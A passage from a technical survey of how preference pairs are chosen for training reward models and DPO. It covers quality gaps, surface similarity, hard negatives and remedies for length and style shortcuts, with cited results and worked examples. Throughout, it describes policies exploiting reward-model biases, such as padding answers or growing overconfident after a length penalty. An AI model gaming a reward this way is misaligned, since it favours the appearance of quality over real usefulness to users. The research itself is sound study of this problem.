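If the oracle is an existing reward model that favors longer responses, it can hide a length shortcut, because it counts length as quality and a policy that pads its answers looks successful. Even a perfect oracle doesn't control for surface differences, because the pairs with the widest quality gaps may also differ most in length. To detect reliance on length, researchers would have to test the trained model on pairs where the better response is shorter, or where the two responses look alike.

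*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reported a similar result for DPO on Anthropic's preference data. Training on 20,000 easy pairs gave an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for all 80,000. PPO, by contrast, did best with prompts from the whole dataset.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) uses "hard" for prompts that the starting model usually fails, so its findings need not contradict the GRPO result. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every response gets the same score, but it can learn from a hard prompt that the model occasionally solves. The gap between good and bad responses to such a prompt can still be wide.

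### Selecting pairs by a reward model's margin

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference pairs and used its scores, rather than an oracle's, to select pairs. They kept the pairs with the largest absolute difference between the two responses' scores and trained a second reward model on them. They then used the second model to train a policy with PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the chosen response in the test data.

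| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The researchers reported the best result from several subset sizes, but they did the same for the random subsets, so this doesn't explain the lead over them. Wide-margin pairs also helped DPO, raising its win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. When the researchers instead kept the pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models ranked fewer than half of the test pairs correctly.

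Results usually got worse when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half of the data. They suspect that the remaining pairs taught the reward model too simple a preference. The easy-negative hypothesis predicts this drop in performance, although having fewer pairs could also cause it.

The researchers' reward models were about equally accurate on the test pairs whichever subset they trained on. The improvement was in calibrated accuracy, their term for the average probability that a model gives to the chosen response. A model can raise that figure by becoming more confident, so an increase is weak evidence of better judgement.

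Lin and colleagues also support the filter with a calculation. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would pick the chosen response. Using one label per pair sets $p$ to 1, which changes the pair's loss by $(1-p)m$, where $m$ is the margin as before. They conclude that wide gaps reduce this error by bringing $p$ closer to 1.

However, a wide gap also raises $m$. If $p = \sigma(m)$, the error is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at a margin of 1, and 0.14 at a margin of 3, so close pairs do not always have the largest error. The gradient supports their argument better, because its error with respect to the margin is $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a tie and only 0.05 at a margin of 3.

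### Wider gaps in reasoning data

Lee and colleagues widened the quality gap by changing the model that wrote the chosen solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected solutions, while models with 4 billion to 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones. A language model scored the solutions on a five-point scale. For step coherence, which measures whether each step follows from the one before, the average gap grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

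Unlike the science and coding scores, maths scores barely changed as the gap grew, even though all the training problems were in maths. The researchers suspect that the model they trained was already too good at maths to improve much. The stronger models probably also wrote in a different style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap.

Lee and colleagues then fixed the two generators and selected the pairs with the widest judged gaps in quality. On hard maths problems, training on 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 percentage points of the 60% accuracy reached with all 16,500. On some tests, the smaller set did better. A developer can therefore discard most of the pairs with little loss of accuracy, but 5,000 random pairs might have done nearly as well.

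Another of their experiments raises doubts about what DPO learns from such pairs. One model wrote both solutions in each pair, and the researchers tried every combination of correct and incorrect solutions. The starting model scored about 71.1% on maths. Preferring correct solutions over incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, but every other combination also raised the score, including incorrect solutions preferred over correct ones. The smallest gain, to 71.9%, came from pairs in which both solutions were wrong.

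Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning. But pairs that favour an incorrect solution over a correct one should usually favour worse reasoning too, so some of the gain probably doesn't depend on the chosen response being better.

### Difficult pairs and the exceptions to a shortcut

Difficulty can also mean how badly a trained model ranks a pair. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and calculated its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with different splits and averaged each pair's losses. A high average loss means that models trained on other pairs don't learn to rank that pair correctly.

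Across four models and two datasets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs worked better than training on all of them. The table gives results for two of the models on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length.

| Model | All pairs, raw | All pairs, adjusted | Easiest half, raw | Easiest half, adjusted |
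|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 15.1% | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

With all the pairs, the adjusted rate is higher than the raw one. With the easiest half of the pairs, it is lower, which suggests that the responses became longer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses and suspect a bias in the data. But length doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the adjusted rates rose by 12 and 7 points.

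In the linear reward model from earlier, this kind of filter could strengthen a length bias. Suppose the model has learned $(a,b) = (1,2)$, and the chosen response in each of two pairs is better by 1. In the first pair it is also longer by 1, so the margin is 3 and the loss is 0.049. In the second it is shorter by 1, so the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.313. The quality gaps are identical, but a filter that removes high-loss pairs removes the second pair, which would have pushed $b$ down.

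Lin and colleagues' filter could have the same effect, because it would keep the pair with an absolute difference of 3 before the one with a difference of 1. A filter that used the true quality gap would treat the two pairs alike. Selecting pairs that a model is confident about can therefore remove the exceptions to its shortcut, even if selecting wide-gap pairs does not.

All four models also scored lower on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, after training on the easiest half of the pairs than after ordinary DPO. Mistral's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5, Llama's from 54.8 to 48.8, Qwen's from 82.8 to 80.4 and Gemma's from 44.4 to 43.7. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the difficult pairs involved maths, and that Mistral often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6.

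These results fit the hypothesis better than the chat results do. Training on easy pairs improved responses according to a general judge but weakened performance on problems where a single mistake can make the answer wrong.

Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs helped smaller models most, so advice based on small models may not hold for much larger ones.

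### Label errors in close pairs

To check whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40%. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that label errors are not the main cause of the drop. But the test can only rule out the possibility that most of the pairs were mislabelled, because if 30% of the labels were wrong, swapping every pair would make 70% wrong.

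Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence that close pairs are noisier. They asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its verdict was unanimous for fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest score differences, compared with more than half in the fifth with the largest. GPT-4 also agreed more often with the original human labels when the score difference was larger.

Repeated labelling can reduce the noise, but close pairs need more labels. According to Lin and colleagues, estimating an even split among annotators to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 labels, while a 90-to-10 split takes 35. Deng and colleagues take the cheaper approach of selecting pairs with wide margins, because they think noisy pairs cause DPO's parameters to shrink.

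This problem is less serious when correctness is easy to check, as with the two nearly identical proofs in the earlier examples.

### Results that favour close pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better alignment from pairs with small implicit reward margins. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) gives the usual explanation that pairs with a wide margin produce a weak gradient. This applies only if the model has learned to recognise the quality gap. In the earlier memorization study, wide user margins hardly helped reward models rank unseen pairs, so a wide gap doesn't guarantee a weak gradient.

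D'Oosterlinck and colleagues produced close pairs through the light revisions described earlier. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve the clarity, correctness and engagement of responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one example, the revision corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three. It also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so even a light revision can contain padding.

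They call this method CLAIR, for contrastive learning from AI revisions, and compared it with three other ways of building pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with several losses, including DPO and one of their own, called APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the policy's implied reward. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so training can make both responses less likely. APO-zero raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's.

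The last two columns show the largest change in points over 18 training checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

| Source of the pairs | Shared tokens | Character edits | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's response | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges two of the model's own responses | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
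| A judge compares responses from other models | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh response; the model's own | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The comparison between revisions and fresh responses is the most informative. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response in both datasets, but the revisions worked much better with either loss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to fewer irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The quality gaps may also have differed, because a fresh response could improve on the original by more or less than a revision.

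This is evidence that small surface distances help, but it doesn't show that small quality gaps do. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say the revised responses may be vastly better than the originals.

The advantage of revisions over pairs from an ordinary judge is also less certain. With DPO, the judged pairs did better. On a later version of the benchmark, revisions led by only 0.6 points with APO-zero and still trailed slightly with DPO.

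Training on revisions didn't prevent responses from getting longer. With DPO, average length grew by 966 characters after training on revisions and by 597 after training on fresh responses. With APO-zero, it grew by 520 and 243, respectively. The chosen response can share most of its words with the rejected one and still be consistently longer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the revising model not to add length.

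### Hard negatives within a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that these models often accept steps that sound plausible but are wrong. One reason is that most steps in the training data are correct. In PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for each step, 73% of the steps are correct.

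The researchers wanted pairs that began with the same partial solution, with one continuing with a right step and the other with a wrong step. They got about 26,000 from human labels. To get more, they used later steps from the same solution as negatives. In the solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct, but it doesn't belong directly after the first line of working. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs.

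They argue that random steps from other problems are too easy because they are unrelated to the current one, and that artificial errors can leave traces that a model can exploit. The table shows how their changes affected a published process reward model on a benchmark of individual steps.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
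| Pairwise loss, human-labelled steps only | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Separate label for each step, with later-step negatives | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, later-step negatives, easier pairs first | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The new negatives helped much more with a pairwise loss than with separate labels. But the comparison doesn't include random steps from other problems, so it can't show how much the difficulty of the negatives matters.

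The full method also rejected three times as many correct steps as the original model. This may be because a solver can sometimes legitimately skip ahead, so some later steps are wrongly labelled as errors. These negatives brought a trade-off, as did the harder image comparisons, which strengthened one feature at the expense of another. Agrawal and colleagues also discarded pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order because they considered them too difficult to learn from reliably.

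They argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Suppose 30% of a policy's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those and 60% of the wrong ones. A random accepted solution is then correct only 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.42) = 42% of the time, however many solutions the policy samples. If the verifier instead rejected every wrong solution and some of the correct ones, the policy would need more samples, but every accepted solution would be correct.

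When the researchers used the new model to train a small policy, the policy's GSM8K score rose from 31.2% to 42.5%, but its scores on two harder maths benchmarks fell slightly.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) applied a similar idea to whole solutions in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. They chose rejected solutions that were nearly correct and that the model had given with high confidence. Three small models did better at maths when trained on these pairs than on random ones. The method also weighted some pairs more than others, so the harder negatives may not account for all of the gain.

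In both maths studies, the two members of a pair can be similar in content even though one is clearly wrong. The studies therefore conflict less with the evidence for wide quality gaps than the term "hard negative" suggests.

### Measuring gap and distance separately

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine the quality gap and surface distance in one measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

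$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores from an existing reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting policy. DCRM is high when the reward margin is large and the responses otherwise differ little.

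Suppose a pair has a reward margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 49. The numerator of its DCRM is about 0.01 and the denominator is 350. Huang and Goyal multiply the ratio by 1,000 in their results, which gives a DCRM of 0.029. A second pair with the same margin, an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability difference of 24 has a DCRM of 0.080. The first pair's margin would have to be almost three times as large to match it.

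The linear reward model gives a reason to use a ratio. If every pair has the same differences $\Delta q$ and $\Delta\ell$, gradient descent from zero raises the weights $a$ and $b$ in proportion to $\Delta q$ and $\Delta\ell$. With a quality gap of 3 and a length difference of 1, the model puts three times as much weight on quality as on length. It then correctly ranks a response above one that is worse by 1 but longer by 2. With a quality gap of 1 and the same length difference, it ranks that pair incorrectly. In this model, a wide quality gap protects against the shortcut as long as the length difference doesn't grow with it.

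DCRM is an imperfect measure of this ratio because it ignores the direction of the differences. Length becomes a shortcut only if the chosen response is usually longer. Pairs with large length differences in both directions would get a low DCRM, yet they are useful for teaching a model to ignore length. DCRM can also be too high for near-duplicates. A pair with a margin of only 0.001, two edits and a log-probability difference of 1 has a DCRM of 0.063, higher than the first pair above, even though its label could easily be wrong at such a small margin.

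Huang and Goyal trained three models with DPO on several datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which started with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval:

| Source of the pairs | Token edits | Reward margin | DCRM | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own five responses | 434 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 22.8% |
| Best and worst of five from Gemma 2 9B | 370 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 24.6% |
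| Best and worst of five from Mistral 7B | 526 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 19.4% |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, labelled by the reward model | 542 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 20.0% |
| The same responses, with Gemma 2 always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 10.3% |

The last two datasets contain identical responses, so the difference in win rate must come from the labels. Always choosing Gemma 2 reverses about 30% of the reward model's labels and makes every label predictable from the generator's habits. Pairs from a single generator avoid the second problem, and they did as well or better here.

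Over a larger set of training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Larger reward margins and smaller distances were therefore both associated with better results. DCRM, which combines them, predicted the improvement only slightly better than the log-probability difference did alone.

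### Does the conflict disappear?

Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose new pairs from the same pools of responses. For Llama 3.2's own responses, this lowered the average reward margin from 0.042 to 0.036 and the edit distance from 434 to 356. The win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%, so pairing more similar responses seems to have helped even though the quality gap shrank slightly.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same change made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that its responses were already so similar that there was little distance left to remove. They also tried leaving out parts of the measure:

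| How the pair was selected | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Largest reward margin | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Highest DCRM | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| Highest DCRM without edit distance | 24.0% | 14.6% |
| Smallest distance, ignoring the reward margin | 14.8% | 13.0% |

For this model, the quality gap mattered much more than the surface distance. Choosing the widest margin and ignoring distance worked about as well as the full measure, while choosing the most similar responses without regard to quality removed most of the benefit on AlpacaEval.

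Measuring surface distance and quality gap separately resolves much of the apparent conflict. The CLAIR results support small surface distances, the results of Wibisono and colleagues support large quality gaps, and a pair can have both. The disagreement over model confidence remains, because Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs do harm, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* found that pairs with small margins help.

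None of these studies varies the quality gap and surface distance fully independently. Huang and Goyal's last comparison comes closest, but it has no set of pairs with a small gap and a large distance, and its pairs with the smallest distance probably also have noisier labels. CLAIR changes the distance without holding the gap fixed.

A full test would use four training sets, one for each combination of wide or narrow quality gaps and large or small surface differences. The sets would be equal in size and have equally reliable labels. Researchers would then test the trained reward models on pairs where length or style favours the worse response. If wide gaps themselves encourage shortcuts, the models trained on both wide-gap sets should do badly. If surface differences are responsible, the model trained on wide gaps with small surface differences should do well.

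## Attempts to remove shortcuts, and the ones that replace them

CLAIR and DCRM favour pairs whose responses look alike. Developers can also keep the original pairs and change the rest of the training so that surface differences no longer help predict the label. Four remedies of this kind differ mainly in how much the developer must know about the shortcut beforehand.

### Responses written for other prompts

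Both responses in an ordinary preference pair answer the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without using the prompt, from cues such as length, bold text and stock phrases. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to remove every such cue in *RRM*. These cues stay the same when a response is paired with a different prompt, but a good answer to one prompt is usually a bad answer to another.

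Their method shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt borrows the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts. This allows 14 new pairs per prompt:

- Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one. The prompt's own response counts as chosen, even if it lost its original comparison.
- Six pairs match two borrowed responses with each other and count as ties.

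If chosen responses tend to be long, a prompt's own chosen response is often longer than the borrowed one, but its own rejected response is often shorter. These differences cancel on average over the eight pairs. Singhal and colleagues' random re-pairing used only one of these combinations, a prompt's own rejected response with a borrowed chosen one.

Most of the new pairs are easy, because one response is off topic. The researchers therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. About a third remained, and adding them increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final dataset chosen responses were slightly shorter on average. This is probably because the filter keeps pairs in which the model scores the off-topic response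 too highly, and those responses are often long.

Liu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with the new one, and average response length fell from 2,416 characters to 1,723. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only slightly, to 51.7%. In another test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. The new reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to pick responses with that phrase.

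They also argue that training on these pairs removes all influence of prompt-independent features, which is too strong. A reward model could give 0 to any off-topic response, and 10 points plus a bonus for length to any on-topic response. It would get all 14 new pairs right and still rank on-topic responses by length alone. The results suggest that training doesn't produce such a model, but the new pairs don't rule it out. The method also can't address flattery, because whether a response flatters the user depends on the prompt.

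### The same content at a different length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, target length alone:

1. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses in two ways. Some versions kept the content but matched the length of the other response, for example by cutting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details.
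3. A reference reward model compared the responses before and after the changes in length. If its preference reversed in more than half of the comparisons, the pair counted as length-biased. This happened for 47% of pairs.
4. For the biased pairs, they trained a reward model to prefer the shorter response to a length-matched version of the longer one. They also trained it to prefer original responses to worse versions of the same length.

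The original reward model agreed with 24.9% of Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response, and the retrained one agreed with 49.3%. With PPO, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while its average response length fell from 2,048 characters to 1,118. Brevity alone doesn't explain this gain, because a policy trained with a different length correction averaged 1,026 characters and won only 12.2%.

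Random guessing would also match about half of the votes, so the retrained model may have stopped favouring length without learning much about quality. A model that always preferred the shorter response would score 100%, so the test can't detect overcorrection, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. The new labels are also uncertain, because the researchers switched the preference from the longer response to the shorter one based on the reference model's reversal, not a person's judgement.

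Kim and colleagues argue that repeated training on equal-length pairs gradually weakens a preference for length. Such pairs don't change the length coefficient in the linear reward model, so the preference may have fallen because quality and length share parameters in a real network. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, agreement stayed at 24.8%.

### Changing one quality at a time

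Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, specify what counts as quality instead of what counts as a shortcut. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that matter for an answer, such as accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite the answer so that one attribute gets better or worse while little else changes. The better version is labeled as the chosen response.

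Rewriting an answer can introduce a new shortcut, since a clearer version may also be longer. Crome therefore pairs the two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither version answers the new question, so clarity no longer matters, and the model has to ignore the remaining difference in length. As with RRM, a model could learn to predict these ties by first checking whether the answers are on topic, and still rely on length when they are.

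Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, a robustness test that alters benchmark items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on the unaltered items, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Most of its lead over RRM therefore comes from higher accuracy on the unaltered items. Crome without any ties did worse than every version that included them.

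Developers don't need a list of shortcuts, but they depend on how the language model assesses quality. If it counts bold text as part of clarity, the reward model will learn from its rewrites to favour bold text. Crome's average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 87.8% when Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rewrites and 85.2% when they used a smaller open model, both above RRM's 82.5%.

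### Giving less weight to fragile pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs and change how much each one counts. Simple rules edit the chosen response to remove formatting, repetition, confident phrasing or extra length. For maths and code, the edits must keep every number. During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions, and the pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

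$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. Suppose a pair has a margin of 2.0, and two edits change it to 1.9 and 1.5. The average change is 0.3, so the weight is 0.7. If the edits instead reduced the margin to 0.8 and 0.2, the average change would be 1.5 and the weight would fall to the minimum of 0.1.

The linear reward model shows why this helps. Suppose the chosen response is always better by 1, but is longer by 1 in three quarters of the pairs and shorter by 1 in the rest. With the quality coefficient $a$ fixed at 1, ordinary training settles at a length coefficient $b$ of 0.76. Removing the extra length changes the margin by $b$, so pairs with a longer chosen response get a weight of $1-b$. The other pairs keep their full weight, because DynaCF shortens a chosen response only when it is the longer one.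 With these weights, $b$ settles at 0.40. Unlike a filter that drops high-loss pairs, this method keeps the exceptions to the shortcut, but it only reduces the bias.

The results fit this picture. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs where style favours the better response (Easy), is matched (Normal), or favours the worse one (Hard). The table shows accuracy for models based on Qwen3:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
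|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| 8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate in all three columns. DynaCF narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 50 points to 41 for the smaller model and from about 41 to 36 for the larger, so most of the reliance on style remained.

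The timing of the weights also mattered. When Liu and colleagues calculated them once before training, the smaller model's accuracy on Hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Weights calculated that early can't identify the pairs that will encourage a shortcut, because the model hasn't learned it yet.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares accuracy on RewardBench before and after each remedy. The Crome results are for the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model, and the DynaCF results are for the 4-billion-parameter model.

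| Remedy | What developers must know | Average accuracy | Largest drop in a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | No specific shortcut | 80.6% to 84.2% | Reasoning, 94.6% to 90.6% |
| Length rewrites | That length is the shortcut | 48.6% to 50.6% | Chat, 71.8% to 49.1% |
| Crome | Which attributes make an answer good | 81.2% to 87.8% | Chat, 97.9% to 97.5% |
| DynaCF | Which surface features to edit | 83.2% to 85.5% | None reported |

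The base models and training data differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the remedies. RRM's drop in reasoning accuracy may also depend on the data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained their own version on UltraFeedback, reasoning accuracy rose slightly. Crome beat RRM on average, but was about 3 points less accurate on hard chat questions in two of their six comparisons.

The length rewrites had the clearest drawback. Before retraining, the reward model's accuracy ranged from 33% to 72% across the four categories, and afterwards it was between 49% and 53% in all of them. Length had apparently helped in chat and hurt in safety, and the model learned little to replace it. DynaCF's drawback was mostly its computational overhead, 12% to 13% over ordinary training.

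### A length penalty that made answers worse

These benchmarks don't show how a policy will behave when trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with the simplest correction, a penalty on length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

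| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But the policy answered far fewer open questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. There was no significant change in how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

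Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one bias pushes the policy towards another. They argue that reward models often penalise hedging, so a policy that is also rewarded for brevity can gain on both counts by leaving out caveats. They didn't test whether this happened.

Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Leaving out caveats could explain the higher confidence, but not the lower accuracy. The experiment therefore shows clearly that a successful length correction can do harm, and less clearly that confidence replaced length. The size of the harm is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the lowest TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

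### Why a fixed test can miss the problem

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their example, a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. The three features follow bell curves with the same spread, and the correction removes length from the sum.

Under the usual KL penalty, removing length from the reward changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length in the starting policy's responses, divided by $\beta$. If longer responses tend to be better, for example, a policy that no longer gains from length also loses some quality. With $\beta = 1$, four starting policies give four outcomes:

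| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test responses are identical in all four cases, so every score calculated from them is identical too, even if the testers know the true quality of each response. A larger or more varied test set doesn't help, because the outcome depends on the policy's own responses.

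In the third row, confidence falls. The paper uses "substitution" for any change in another shortcut feature, up or down, which is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. The proof also works with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, and confidence then rises by 0.5.

The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with how well policies performed under it. In theory, a fixed test can also work if its responses come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, because testers can then reweight the responses to estimate the outcome. The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

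The researchers also found this problem in an existing correction, which fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, which matter more for training a policy, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When one of the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to school maths problems, the correction lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

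### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't check a stated set of other shortcut features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the remedy's effect on policy quality.

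RRM, the length rewrites and Crome are among the twelve. This means that a feature they didn't measure could have got worse, not that they failed. Crome came closer than most to checking for this, since it measured both length and refusals. Its reward model increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The survey doesn't include DynaCF, whose results all come from fixed benchmarks.

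The evaluation they recommend has five parts:

1. Use the original and corrected rewards to train a policy, or to pick the best of many responses, with at least two starting models from different families.
2. Measure the change in quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
3. Measure features that the correction didn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
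4. Report how widely the reward scores spread before and after the correction. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects the policy as much as halving $\beta$.
5. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction to see whether it was simply too strong.

They prove that measuring quality and the other features on the policy's own responses is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which use those same measurements. In practice, the evaluation can detect changes only in the features it measures, and it needs a good measure of quality. Their own length penalty would have looked harmless if MMLU had been the only measure.

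### Is this the same trade-off as with hard negatives?

Robinson and colleagues' harder comparisons helped image encoders learn shape and texture but made them learn colour less well. The length penalty also fixed one feature and made others worse, but for a different reason. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during policy training leaves the coefficients of the other features unchanged, because features don't compete for room in a reward as they do in an encoder's output. The policy's behaviour still changes because length is correlated with other features of its responses.

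The parallel is closer when developers retrain the reward model on different pairs. Suppose the linear reward model has confidence as a third feature, and the chosen response leads by 1 in quality, length and confidence in every pair. Gradient descent from zero raises all three coefficients equally, to 1 each at a margin of 3. If the chosen response is instead longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, the length coefficient stays at zero and the other two reach 1.5. Balancing length this way increases the weight on quality by half, but it increases the weight on confidence by the same amount.

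Hard negatives work similarly. When colour no longer separates the candidates, the encoder learns another feature that does, which may be shape or an irrelevant detail such as the background.

There is some evidence that this happens in trained models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which correcting for one known shortcut increased reliance on another. Among reward models, the best example so far is OffsetBias, whose debiasing weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists. This is only one model, and its developers changed many pairs at once, so the result can't show that the weaker preference for bold text caused the stronger one for lists.
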